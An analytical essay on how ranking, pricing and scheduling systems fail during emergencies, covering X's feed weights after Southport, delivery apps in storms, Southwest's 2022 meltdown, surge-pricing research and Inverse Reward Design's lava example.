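| Predicted action | Weight | Rumour | Police statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
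| Repost | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Block, mute or "show less" | −74 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Report | −369 | 0.05% | 0% |
| **Score** | | **0.48** | **0.07** |

The rumour scores about seven times as high as the police statement, even though people are twice as likely to like the statement. The formula leaves out whether a post is true, so falsehood is an omitted harm. Replies are also a misread signal. A long thread usually suggests an interesting conversation, but after an attack it may consist of frightened people and others telling them the story is false. Those corrections raise the rumour's score as much as agreement does.

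The code also multiplies the scores of paying subscribers' posts by about four for their followers and about two for everyone else, which would raise the rumour in the table to 0.96 among non-followers. By mid-2024, a subscriber could get a verification badge without proving their identity.

Amnesty International argues that the safeguards in the code work too late because they depend on users reporting a post that has already spread. But the weights apply to the predicted chance of a report, so the software could in principle demote a rumour before anyone reported it. In the example, the rumour would fall level with the police statement if that predicted chance rose from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 620. Whether this happens depends on what the model has learned from earlier posts, which X has not published. A rumour shown mostly to people inclined to believe it would probably attract many replies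 and few reports.

Even a complete copy of the formula would show only what the system rewards. To learn how a particular rumour spread, an investigator would also need the trained model and records of where each view came from. Amnesty International acknowledges most of these limits. X had not updated its published ranking weights since March 2023, so the published code may not match what was running 16 months later. The training data and the filters for abusive posts were also secret, so no one outside the company could reconstruct how it ranked posts during the riots.

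By a separate estimate, posts speculating that the killer was Muslim, a refugee, a foreigner or someone who had arrived by boat had 27 million impressions within 24 hours of the attack. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so one person can account for many. The total also doesn't separate posts that the ranking software promoted from those that people found through a search, a friend's repost or the list of trending topics, where the invented name appeared.

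A separate analysis found that posts containing that name were seen over 420,000 times. If the two counts are comparable, these views were less than 2 percent of the total. Blocking the name, the simplest emergency measure for a platform, would have left most of the speculation visible.

Amnesty International also looked at 292 posts from August 3 to 8 by Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist with about 900,000 followers. About 15 percent passed a million views, which suggests they reached well beyond his followers. But people reshare far more during a crisis, and Amnesty concedes that this could account for some of the reach. A stronger test would compare the same posts in a ranked feed and a chronological one.

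Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, concluded that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the disorder, but this doesn't establish how much the ranking contributed. Amnesty International wrote to X on July 18, 2025, asking among other things whether it had demoted the false name or used emergency measures, such as the "break glass" steps that some other platforms describe. Amnesty had received no reply when it published its findings.

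### Couriers in a flood, a typhoon and a blizzard

Delivery apps, unlike news feeds, have to send people outside. Storms increase the demand for deliveries and discourage couriers from working. On an ordinary rainy evening, it makes sense to offer more pay to bring more couriers out. In a flood, doing so puts them in danger, which an objective made up of completed orders and delivery times does not measure.

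On the night of September 1, 2021, flooding in the New York area killed at least 17 people and shut down the subway. A widely shared video showed a courier with a bag of food pushing his electric bike through knee-deep water. The viral tweet blamed Grubhub, but it was unclear which app had arranged the order, according to Fortune's opinion column *Delivery apps shouldn't take orders during disasters* (2021). Grubhub said it had paused some locations, and DoorDash said it had switched off deliveries in parts of the city, but neither gave details.

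According to the column, the video proves that at least one company's response was too narrow. That is likely, but the courier may have accepted the order before the water rose or before his app paused the area. Refusing new orders doesn't help someone already carrying one, so an app also needs a rule for deliveries in progress, such as telling the courier to stop somewhere safe and paying for the trip anyway.

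On November 11, 2025, as Typhoon Fung-wong approached, Taipei suspended work in 12 of its villages (small administrative districts). Foodpanda stopped taking orders, but Uber Eats continued. Chien and Hess (2025) report in *Taiwan food delivery apps clash over typhoon suspensions* that a team from the broadcaster TVBS ordered coffee in one of the villages, Cuishan, and received it 50 minutes later. The courier had accepted the job because Uber Eats hadn't told its couriers about the suspension. Uber Eats said it was investigating.

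A single coffee order doesn't show how many orders went through, but the test established the app, the time and the place, all of which were uncertain in the New York video. The test also sent a courier out in a typhoon. In Taipei, officials had named the affected districts, and one app acted on that information while its competitor did not. During the Los Angeles fires of 2017, by contrast, nobody had sent the navigation apps a boundary.

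An official declaration can also fail to protect people at risk. When a blizzard hit New York on February 22 and 23, 2026, the city banned non-essential travel but exempted food delivery. An app designed to stop only when the ban applied to it would have kept operating. DoorDash and Grubhub suspended service for much of the storm anyway, according to Streetsblog NYC's *HungryPanda Pressured Delivery Workers in Dangerous Blizzard, Workers Say*.

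HungryPanda, a smaller app, stayed open. A courier named Lin Cunjiao told Streetsblog NYC that a dispatcher had urged him to work. He agreed to nearby deliveries because the company had frozen his account five or six times in two months. He had to push his bike through the snow and fell two or three times. After he refused a trip that would have taken an hour, he said, the dispatcher sent him to five or six restaurants that had already closed, then locked him out of his account.

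HungryPanda denied pressuring anyone. It said it had no courier registered under Lin's name and that its records for February 23 contained only one cancellation caused by a closed restaurant. A screenshot on Instagram supports the claim that dispatchers encouraged couriers to work, but the only evidence of the alleged retaliation is Lin's account. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection said it had received similar reports and was investigating. The company's dispatch records and Lin's messages could probably settle the matter.

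Lin's orders came from a human dispatcher, which complicates the common remedy of deferring to a person when automated decisions are bad. That remedy helps when the person can weigh something the software leaves out. If HungryPanda's dispatchers had to fill as many orders as possible, they had much the same objective as an algorithm would, and they could also plead and threaten. A person in charge of a storm response therefore needs permission to leave orders unfilled.

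Voluntary suspensions may also send the most business to the company that takes the most risk, because when the two large apps close, customers can turn to whichever app is still open. Streetsblog NYC gives no order figures that would show whether this happened.

### How Southwest lost track of its crews

Between December 21 and 29, 2022, a winter storm and its aftermath led Southwest Airlines to cancel about 16,700 flights, stranding some two million passengers. For many of the later flights, the airline had enough planes and pilots but could not match them with each other.

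Southwest divided this task between two programs. One, nicknamed the Baker, rearranges planes and passengers after a disruption. The other, GE's SkySolver, reassigns pilots and flight attendants. Casey Murray, the president of the pilots' union, told the Senate that the Baker takes little account of crews, so the two programs could produce contradictory plans (Murray (2023), in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*).

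Southwest's chief operating officer told the same hearing that extreme cold had shut down almost all of the airline's flights at Denver and Chicago Midway for more than a day each (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). A quarter of its crews were based at those two airports. Crews generally work three-day assignments that take them around the country, so a cancellation on the first day leaves later flights without a crew. For example, a Denver crew might be due to fly to Phoenix and then take a different plane to San Diego. If the crew can't leave Denver, the San Diego flight has no crew, even though the weather in Phoenix is good.

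Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before departure. As communication among its control centres broke down, it began cancelling them repeatedly and at short notice. Schedulers couldn't enter the changes fast enough, and SkySolver needs current records to determine who is available. Once the records fell behind, the software had no way to work through the backlog of flights that should already have left and crews who were no longer where the database placed them.

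Both sides agree about what SkySolver was designed to do. Murray testified that it "was never designed to look back". According to Insider Monkey's *Southwest Airlines Co. (NYSE:LUV) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Bob Jordan told reporters in January 2023 that the software "did perform as intended" but that nobody had foreseen a need to solve past problems. The intended use did not include a disaster of this size.

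Michael Santoro, the union's vice president, made a more specific claim in CBS News' *What caused Southwest's holiday meltdown?*, where he said the infrastructure could not process more than about 300 crew reassignments. The report doesn't specify whether he meant per day, per run of the software or in total. Watterson's testimony contains no such limit, and Murray left it out of his own list of key numbers. The figure could be a fixed cap in the program or a rule of thumb for when schedulers lose control.

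The scale of the cancellations matters more than the exact figure. Southwest cancelled more than 2,000 flights a day for several days. Even if each change took care of six cancelled flights, that would require more than 333 changes a day. Performance also kept getting worse past the limit, instead of levelling off as it would in a system that degrades gracefully, because every unrecorded change made the next solution less reliable.

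### Why people could not catch up by hand

Schedulers resorted to searching the records themselves. They first had to find the crews, and the airline's labour contracts required telephone calls in these situations. The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022) reports that some crew members posted screenshots showing they had been on hold for eight hours or more. Waiting used up the hours they could legally work, so a crew that could have flown at noon might need to rest by evening.

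New problems also kept undoing finished plans. By December 23, managers expected to start the next day in a much better position. Then fog stopped flights in San Diego and a glitch slowed refuelling in Denver, according to internal memos cited by Beene (2022) in *Southwest Air's execs overwhelmed by winter storm*. Watterson wrote to employees on Christmas Day that the work was "highly manual" and that extra people alone could not fix it. This makes sense because the assignments depend on one another. Two schedulers working from old records can assign the same reserve pilot to different flights, and adding a third scheduler makes this more likely.

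The trouble outlasted the storm because schedulers still had a backlog of broken crew assignments to repair. Suppose bad weather breaks 400 assignments a day and schedulers can repair 300. After four days, the backlog is 400. If the weather then clears and only 250 assignments break each day, the backlog shrinks by 50 a day and takes another eight days to clear. Cancelling most of the schedule might cut new breakages to 80 a day, in which case the backlog would shrink by 220 a day and be gone in less than two days.

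Southwest eventually did something similar when it decided on December 26 to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. It resumed a full schedule on December 30. The smaller, simpler schedule was a fallback that people could manage, but the airline adopted it two days after crew scheduling had become the main problem. Explaining the delay, Jordan told The Wall Street Journal that "the key to recovery is typically, keep operating," and that things usually improve after three or four days. His experience came from storms that had not overwhelmed the scheduling system.

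The fallback also caused problems. Murray testified that the airline cancelled flights it considered "un-crewed" even though very few of them lacked an assigned captain and first officer. That broke more connections between crews and planes. During the disruption, Southwest flew 517 planes without passengers to reposition them, many on routes it had cancelled. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers instead of piloting. The clean restart on December 30 is good evidence that a large cut worked, but an earlier cut based on accurate crew lists might have stranded fewer people.

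### The union's account and the company's

Murray said the root cause was years of underinvestment in technology and poor scheduling practices, which the union had been warning about since 2014, while Watterson said it was weak preparation for winter. In the exchange that Senator Maria Cantwell's office published in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), Watterson said that a software fix would go live the next day but that most of the work would go into things like de-icing trucks and cold-proof equipment.

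Either repair might have been enough. The airline in the example above would have avoided a backlog if it could have fixed 400 assignments a day, or if better winter equipment had kept broken assignments to 300. The more useful question is which repair would also help in the next disruption, which may not involve ice.

On that question the union has the better evidence. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida, against which de-icing trucks would have been useless, set off a similar breakdown that cancelled over 2,200 flights and cost $75 million. Southwest's own statements during the 2022 crisis also support the union. Watterson told employees on December 26 that the airline's technology could not match crews with available aircraft. The next day, the head of crew scheduling wrote that the company had been "long aware of the limitations of our current tools", according to The Air Current's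 *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023). By February, Jordan was saying that the crisis "wasn't a technology event". The earlier messages deserve more weight because the company wrote them before it had to answer to Congress.

The union's case has weaknesses too. The union was negotiating a new contract, which gave it reason to fault management. Murray also said that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, which suggests that the program alone was not to blame. He attributes Southwest's trouble to combining SkySolver with outdated practices and a patchwork of other systems. That is plausible, but comparing the airlines directly would require data on how many short-notice changes each one gave the software.

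The federal penalty doesn't resolve the dispute. The Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million in December 2023 for its treatment of customers, including poor notification and late refunds. As part of the settlement, the department closed its investigation into whether the holiday schedule had been realistic, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown*.

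Southwest has since changed more than its software. Watterson testified that the airline had improved a dashboard that alerts managers when operations approach preset limits, and had arranged for extra staff to step in at the first sign of a backlog. The preset limits give the airline a trigger that doesn't depend on executives admitting that their usual approach has failed. He cited good performance during a federal computer outage in January 2023 as an early test, but that outage didn't involve a storm or the closure of two crew bases.

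American Airlines had similar trouble in January 2026. Days after a storm hit its hubs at Dallas-Fort Worth and Charlotte, it was still cancelling 16 percent of its daily flights, while Delta and United had returned to normal, according to FlightGlobal's *CEO Isom*. The flight attendants' union told Good Morning America (2026) that stranded crews were sleeping in airports and struggling to reach the scheduling department. The travel blog View from the Wing reported from internal union minutes that the airline's Crew Recovery Tool had failed. American's chief executive maintained that the airline recovered from disruptions better than any of its competitors.

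The minutes are second-hand and include no explanation of how the tool failed, so the resemblance may be superficial. Still, the case weakens a popular explanation that Southwest suffered in 2022 because its planes fly from city to city instead of returning to a hub. American operates from hubs, and it also had crews waiting in airports for instructions.

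## Measured effects of capping prices and retuning feeds

During the Sydney siege, Uber defended its fares by arguing that higher prices bring out more drivers. Uber once tested this claim by accident, when it switched off surge pricing in a busy city.

### A concert and a broken algorithm

At 1:24 a.m. on January 1, 2015, a technical fault disabled Uber's surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes. Fares dropped from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate during New Year's Eve celebrations. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares those minutes with the night of March 21, 2015, when surge pricing was working as a sold-out Ariana Grande concert ended at Madison Square Garden.

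After the concert, up to four times as many people as usual opened the app near the arena. Over 75 minutes, the price multiplier ranged from 1 to 1.8 and was above 1 for 35 minutes. The number of drivers in the area peaked at twice its level earlier that evening. The share of requests that ended in a completed trip held steady, and riders waited 2.6 minutes on average. Requests rose less than app openings because some people saw the price and decided to wait or travel another way.

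During the New Year's outage, waits rose to 8 minutes and 25 percent of requests went unfulfilled, according to the abstract by Hall and colleagues on Uber's website. Other accounts suggest a larger failure. The full paper charts completion rates but gives no figure for the outage, and its statement that "most were left without a ride at all" doesn't fit a failure rate of one in four. Business Insider read the chart as showing that fewer than 20 percent of requests succeeded, but it also put the start of the outage at 12:30, almost an hour too early. Perhaps the abstract averages over a longer period and the chart shows the worst quarter of an hour. Service clearly got worse, but these sources don't settle whether most requests still succeeded.

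Two of the three authors worked for Uber, Hall as its head of economic research and Kendrick as a data scientist. Nosko, a professor at the University of Chicago, used Uber's internal data but took no payment from the company. The outage is still useful evidence because nobody chose when it would happen. But the same fault stopped Uber from collecting data on drivers, so the paper's claim that their numbers fell is an assumption. The concert can't fill this gap because, unlike with a siege, drivers could predict when it would end. They may also have come for the crowd instead of the multiplier. Hall and colleagues acknowledge both problems with the concert data.

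A different outage provides better evidence on drivers. It hid the map of surge prices from some Uber drivers in ten cities while others could still see it. According to *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, seeing the map explained between 10 and 60 percent of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. That range is wide and covers only drivers who were already working, but it suggests that surge prices can draw drivers across a city, and during an attack they would draw them towards the attacker.

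### How low fares can stop the cars

A fare that is too low can also mean that the drivers who do turn up carry fewer passengers. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) explains that when an app runs short of idle cars, it assigns riders to drivers who are far away. Those drivers spend more of their time reaching passengers, which leaves even fewer cars free for the next request.

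In the model, a driver is always idle, on the way to a pickup or carrying a passenger. Let L be the number of drivers, I the number who are idle, and Q the number of trips that begin each minute. If an average pickup takes T minutes and an average ride takes t minutes, then

L = I + TQ + tQ

and therefore

Q = (L − I) / (t + T)

Short pickups require many idle cars, so that one is always close by, but idle cars carry no passengers. As pickups lengthen, fewer cars have to stand idle, and the number of trips rises at first. Beyond some point, the extra driving to reach passengers outweighs this gain and the number of trips falls.

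The table applies the formula to 100 drivers and 15-minute rides. It assumes, for illustration, that pickups take 6 minutes when 10 cars are idle and that quadrupling the idle cars halves the pickup time.

| Average pickup | Idle | On the way to a pickup | Carrying a passenger | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 40 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 26 | 64 | 257 |
| 12 minutes | 2.5 | 43 | 54 | 217 |
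| 24 minutes | 0.6 | 61 | 38 | 153 |

Suppose requests surge while fares stay the same, and pickups lengthen from 6 minutes to 24. Almost every driver is busy, but the city gets 40 percent fewer trips. Drivers' earnings also fall by 40 percent, so some go home. If 20 of 100 drivers leave and pickups still take 24 minutes, the remaining 80 complete only 122 trips an hour. Taxis hailed on the street don't have this problem, because their drivers don't have to drive to the passenger first.

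Castillo and colleagues looked for this pattern in Uber trips in Manhattan between December 2016 and February 2017. For a given number of drivers, trips rose and then fell as pickups lengthened, as the model predicts. Once the number of spare cars dropped below a threshold, cancellations and unserved requests rose steeply. Knoepfle, a co-author, worked for Uber, which also supplied the data, but the prediction was specific enough that the data could have contradicted it.

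Raising the fare ends a wild goose chase by turning some riders away. An app can also refuse riders directly, or send only nearby cars and make everyone else queue. Castillo and colleagues object that refusals make the service unreliable, and that queueing riders don't get to see a car heading towards them as soon as they ask, which riders like. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, their 2025 published version, finds that some changes to matching can prevent the collapse but that surge pricing performs better.

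Those objections are reasonable for an ordinary Saturday night but weak for a few hours after a bombing. In the example above, a rule that kept pickups at 6 minutes would preserve 257 trips an hour however many people requested rides. An authority that caps fares in an emergency should therefore limit pickup distances at the same time. But the limit might leave someone on the edge of the danger zone with no car in range.

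### Who gains from surge pricing

In *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) used Uber's data to estimate the effects of surge pricing compared with charging the same rates at all hours. Measured as shares of Uber's gross revenue, riders gain 3.57 percent, drivers lose 0.98 percent and Uber's current profits fall by 0.50 percent, for a total gain of 2.15 percent. An earlier draft, Castillo (2020), equated a gain of 3.53 percent with 41 cents a trip, which would make the 2.15 percent gain about 25 cents a trip.

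Riders gain from surge pricing, though Uber doesn't, because it lets Uber charge less outside busy times. A company limited to one price has to set it high to avoid wild goose chases when demand peaks. In the model by Castillo and colleagues, the best single price was as high as the 92nd percentile of surge prices.

An emergency cap is a very different policy, because it suspends surges for a night and leaves them in place for the rest of the year. Riders keep the lower fares at other times, and any shortage affects the people who need a car during the emergency. Castillo's estimates don't cover this case. The 2020 draft, which used half a million trips in Houston, has the closest finding: surge pricing hurt only riders who wanted a car during a couple of hours on Friday afternoon and Saturday midday, when prices were highest. Fares also peak in a disaster, so surge pricing could benefit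 riders on average and still hurt people fleeing a fire.

The estimates also measure benefits in money. When cars are scarce, a single price gives rides to whoever is near a driver, while surge pricing gives them to whoever will pay most. The person who pays most on an ordinary evening is often the one with a flight to catch, but in an evacuation it may be the one with the most money. The published version finds that riders at every income level benefit from surge pricing, but it measures this over ordinary weeks.

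Driverless fleets have no drivers to attract with higher fares, so researchers can use them to study the rationing effect of prices alone. *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (2026) simulates a regulator that penalizes such fleets for high prices. Outside busy periods, fares fell and service hardly suffered. At peak hours, people waited longer and more of them gave up, especially in places where surge prices had been limiting demand. The average traveller was better off, but the gap between well-served and badly served areas could widen. A cap on robotaxi fares after an attack would probably have a similar effect, with people waiting longer instead of paying more.

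### Nevada lifts its cap

Nevada banned surge pricing during the public health emergency it declared in March 2020. Between March 2021 and the governor's decision to end the ban, peak waiting times rose by 225 percent, and some riders were waiting half an hour, according to AP's *Sisolak lifts ban on ride-share surge pricing*. Uber blamed the ban for a shortage of drivers.

Bibler and Tremblay (2026), in *Price Caps on Platforms using Dynamic Pricing*, used riders' receipts to measure what happened when Nevada removed its cap, apparently this same ban. They compared the change there with the change elsewhere over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). Prices rose 11 to 17 percent, and the number of rides rose 13 to 16 percent.

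People bought more rides when the price went up, though they usually buy less of something as it gets more expensive. This suggests that many people had wanted rides under the cap and couldn't get them. Bibler and Tremblay estimate that a 10 percent higher price brings out roughly 8 to 11 percent more rides, and that the total benefit of lifting the cap is at most $145,000 to $180,000 a day.

*Price Caps on Platforms Using Dynamic Pricing* (Carballa-Smichowski, 2026), a set of conference comments on the study, praises its design but raises several doubts. The effects are statistically significant as percentages but not as absolute numbers. The welfare calculation leaves out waiting time, so it probably understates the benefit of removing the cap if waits then became shorter. The comments also suggest better measures of COVID restrictions. These matter because rides and prices would rise in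 a reopening state even without a change in the law. The study partly accounts for this, but reopening remains the main alternative explanation for the results.

Nevada's ban applied during a declared emergency, but not the kind that makes people suddenly need a car. Roads were open, and drivers had weeks to decide whether the work was worth doing. None of the studies so far covers a sudden disaster.

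A better opportunity to measure the effects of a price cap came in August 2026, when Nevada's surge ban took effect in Washoe County during the Bug and Fred Mountain fires. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Rideshare Surge Pricing Prohibited During Governor's Declared State of Emergency* (2026) asked passengers to keep screenshots of excessive fares and report them. These reports will identify overcharging but miss people who never found a car. Trip records would show whether waits and refusals rose after the declaration, and a nearby county without a ban could serve as a comparison.

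### Drivers in a real storm

The closest thing to a measurement in a disaster is Uber's own account of its subsidy after Hurricane Sandy. In *Hurricane Sandy / Pricing Update*, Casabian (2012) wrote for the company that doubling drivers' pay "tripled the number of cars on the road". By the Nevada estimate, doubling pay should only about double the number of cars. Drivers may respond more strongly after a storm, or many might have come out without the extra pay once the wind dropped. The post includes no comparison group, and Uber used the figure to justify bringing back surge pricing that morning.

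Some drivers will stay at home whatever the fare. After Hurricane Milton, a part-time driver in the Tampa Bay area named Yvonne told Business Insider that she hadn't gone back to work because many roads were flooded or blocked by trees and power lines. She was helping to support two grandchildren and wanted the money. A higher surge multiplier would not have cleared the roads, and if it had persuaded her to drive, that would have counted as a success by Uber's measures. Such measures leave out the danger to drivers, and to couriers who work in floods.

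Ride-hailing also plays a small part in large evacuations. Wong, Walker and Shaheen (2020), in *Bridging the Gap Between Evacuations and the Sharing Economy*, surveyed 368 people who had evacuated before Hurricane Irma in 2017. Only four (1.1 percent) had used a ride-hailing service, and one of those used it only to get home. The survey reached mostly well-off Floridians with cars, so it probably understates how many people needed a ride. In Miami, almost 20 percent of households have no car.

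Even on ordinary days, ride-hailing services account for only 0.4 percent of all trips in the United States, according to *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall 2026), a review by an economist who is not the Hall at Uber. Tripling the fleet would not be enough to evacuate a city. Private cars have far more room. Only 11 percent of the evacuees in the Irma survey had no spare seatbelt, although luggage would have filled some of the spare seats.

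Wong and colleagues also interviewed 24 experts, most of them from emergency and transportation agencies. The experts worried that drivers wouldn't show up in risky conditions, but were more hopeful about sudden, local events in dense city centres. The research on surge pricing therefore seems most relevant to events like the Sydney siege, where the roads outside the cordon were usable and drivers were already nearby.

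### Is a higher fare fair?

Even if higher fares bring out more cars, many people would still object to them. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked people by telephone to judge how firms set prices and wages. In one question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. 82 percent called this unfair, according to *Ethical dilemmas*, a McGraw Hill teaching handout. The researchers concluded from such answers that people consider it fair for a firm to raise prices to protect its profits, but not to exploit a jump in demand.

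However, the shovels in the survey question were already in the shop, and nothing in the question suggested that a higher price would bring in more. Uber argues that a higher fare puts more cars on the street. The survey is good evidence that a surge will cause anger, but it didn't measure what people would think if they believed Uber's argument.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008) that raising prices in an emergency need not be immoral and that laws against it are unjustified. A central premise is what he calls the nonworseness claim. As a University at Buffalo reading guide summarizes the reasoning, it is permissible to neglect disaster victims, and selling to them at a high price is no worse than neglecting them, since they can still refuse to buy.

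According to Giberson's *Price Gouging*, Jeremy Snyder accepts that markets usually allocate goods well, even after a disaster. But in *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging*, Snyder (2009) argues that efficient supply matters only as a means of giving everyone access to enough of the essentials, and that gouging undermines that access. Zwolinski (2009) counters that high prices have to be judged against realistic alternatives, and that Snyder's alternatives do worse even by the standard of justice.

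The nonworseness claim is most convincing for a driver who would otherwise not have worked. It is less convincing for Uber, whose software was already running in Sydney with cars on the road, so the alternative to a $100 minimum was the same ride at the usual fare. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many extra rides the higher fare creates, a number nobody has published for most attacks. If it creates many, capping it leaves people stranded and Zwolinski has the better case. Snyder's objection is hard to answer if the number of cars is fixed for the next hour, because a surge then only changes who gets them.

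### Paying drivers more without charging riders more

Uber's subsidy after Sandy seems to avoid the argument over exploitation, because riders pay the usual fare. It also meets part of Snyder's objection, because nobody loses a ride for lack of money.

However, when fares stay normal and crowds are frightened, requests can still exceed the larger supply of cars and start a wild goose chase, in which drivers spend much of their time traveling to distant pickups. The subsidy therefore needs a limit on pickup distance or some other way to ration rides. First come, first served would favor people with a charged phone and a good signal. An app could instead give priority to pickups inside an evacuation zone, but then it would be paying drivers extra to enter a dangerous area.

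Someone also has to pay, and Uber complained in its post that it could not do so indefinitely. Walk mentioned proposals for sponsors or users outside the disaster area to contribute, but dismissed them as a distraction.

Spread over a year, though, the cost may be small. In a hypothetical city with 100,000 rides a day and three emergency days a year, suppose the company subsidizes 20,000 rides on each emergency day by $16, the difference between normal and double driver pay on a $20 fare. The annual bill is $960,000, or less than 3 cents per ride. A levy of that size would work like insurance, and by Kahneman and colleagues' rule people should tolerate it, because it covers a real cost. A disaster that lasted a long time or covered several cities would be much harder to fund.

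Another option is to let fares rise but limit the company's share. Bibler and Tremblay estimate that capping Uber's and Lyft's commission at 15 percent would have raised welfare in Nevada by 31 percent compared with the price cap, whereas removing the price cap alone raised it by 12 to 19 percent. Hall, the reviewer, favours a fixed dollar limit over a percentage. A 15 percent commission on a $20 ride is $3, but it becomes $6 if the fare doubles, so the company still profits from the increase. A flat $3 limit removes this incentive to raise fares. The rider still pays the higher fare, however, as with the waived commission after Sandy.

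### Facebook's emergency changes

The operator of a news feed can change how it ranks posts. In November 2020, Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its feed to slow false claims of fraud in the US presidential election. The New York Times reported that month that one of the changes gave more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers. In a formula like the one X published, this would amount to adding a term that is small in ordinary ranking.

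In a large experiment that was already under way, Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months, while others kept Facebook's usual ranking (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). The chronological group saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but its political attitudes did not measurably change. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation.

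Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?*, pointed out that the emergency changes took effect partway through the experiment, so for part of that time the experiment was testing the chronological feed against a ranking that Facebook had adjusted to suppress misinformation. They compared what users saw before and after the changes and estimated that views of misinformation had dropped by at least 24 percent.

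A drop of that size could reverse the conclusion. Suppose the ordinary ranking produces 100 views of misinformation, the emergency ranking 76 and a chronological feed 90. The chronological feed then produces 18 percent more views of misinformation than the emergency ranking, but 10 percent fewer than the ordinary one.

Guess and colleagues published a reply. The criticism doesn't undermine their randomized comparison as a test of the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but it does weaken any inference about the feed in a normal month. The 24 percent estimate is less secure than a randomized result, because the news changed after the election and people may have shared different things. It also covers all 63 emergency measures together, so another platform couldn't tell which ones to copy.

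In a 2026 paper, reducing people's exposure to misinformation by about 70 percent changed none of the attitudes measured. That result should temper claims that a feed can quickly alter people's politics. It is less reassuring about a crisis, where the harm comes from what a few people do within hours, because a rumour can send a few hundred men to a mosque without changing the average answer in a survey.

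### What this means for fast rumours

In the first 24 hours after the Southport murders, speculation about the killer received 27 million impressions. A cut of 24 percent would have left over 20 million, and a cut of 70 percent about 8 million. These estimates are crude because Facebook's changes were made on a different platform, in a different country, and for a different kind of falsehood. They also treat each view as independent, although many people see a rumour only because someone else saw it and passed it on.

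That chain makes timing important. Suppose each person who shares a rumour leads 1.5 others to share it within the next hour. After ten hours, a single post produces about 58 new shares an hour. If a ranking change cuts the 1.5 by 24 percent from the start, the post produces only about 4. If the platform makes the same change after eight hours, it still produces about 33. A modest adjustment can therefore reduce sharing much more if the platform makes it early than if it waits until the next morning.

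Facebook could prepare for the election because it knew the date. A platform gets no warning of a stabbing, so it would need to have the changes ready and someone on duty with permission to use them.

A score for publisher quality can push down a website that has often been wrong, but it doesn't help with an invented name posted by an unknown account, which has no record to score. Slowing every post that spreads unusually fast would limit the false name's reach. It would also slow eyewitness warnings and, unless the platform had exempted official accounts in advance, the police's correction.

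## Theory of acting when the objective may not apply

Fare caps, driver subsidies and emergency ranking changes all need a person to notice the emergency and switch them on. Theorists have studied how a system could infer on its own that its objective does not fit the conditions, and whether it should then act cautiously, ask someone or stop.

### The objective as evidence

A designer writes an objective with certain conditions in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) concludes that an agent should treat the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in those conditions, not as a definition of what to do everywhere.

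"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of a designer named Alice, who builds a robot that crosses open ground to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, and her reward formula favours short trips and penalizes grass. It has no penalty for lava because she never thinks of it. If a strip of lava lies between the robot and the target, a robot that follows the formula literally drives straight into it.

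The method describes a trip by its features, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava. To score the trip, it multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w\* the weights that would express what she really wants, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. The likelihood, meaning the probability that she would write w̃ if she wanted w\*, is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w\*·φ̃)

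Here φ̃ stands for the average feature counts of the trips that the robot would make in M̃ if it followed w̃. The product w\*·φ̃ is therefore the value of those trips by Alice's real standard. The number β expresses how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the probability of each candidate w after seeing what she wrote:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

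P(w) is the prior, the candidate's probability beforehand. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written, so that rating all trips highly doesn't make a candidate more probable.

Suppose Alice can choose between only two rewards. The first penalizes grass and produces a trip of 10 steps, all on dirt. The second doesn't penalize grass and produces a trip of 6 steps, all on grass. She writes the first. If she wants each step to score −1 and each step on grass to score a further −1, the trips are worth −10 and −12. With β = 1, the probability of her writing the first reward is then e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²), or 88 percent. If she doesn't mind grass, the trips are worth −10 and −6, and the probability drops to 1.8 percent. Her choice is therefore evidence of about 49 to 1 that grass matters to her.

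Neither trip touches lava, so in the same calculation its count is zero and its weight drops out of every term. Alice would have been equally likely to write this reward whether she hated lava, liked it or didn't care. The posterior for the lava weight is therefore the same as the prior, even though her formula sets that weight to zero.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be +10, 0 or −10 per step. The direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them on lava, and a detour on dirt takes 10 steps.

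| Lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +14 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| **Average** | **−6** | **−10** |
| **Worst case** | **−26** | **−10** |

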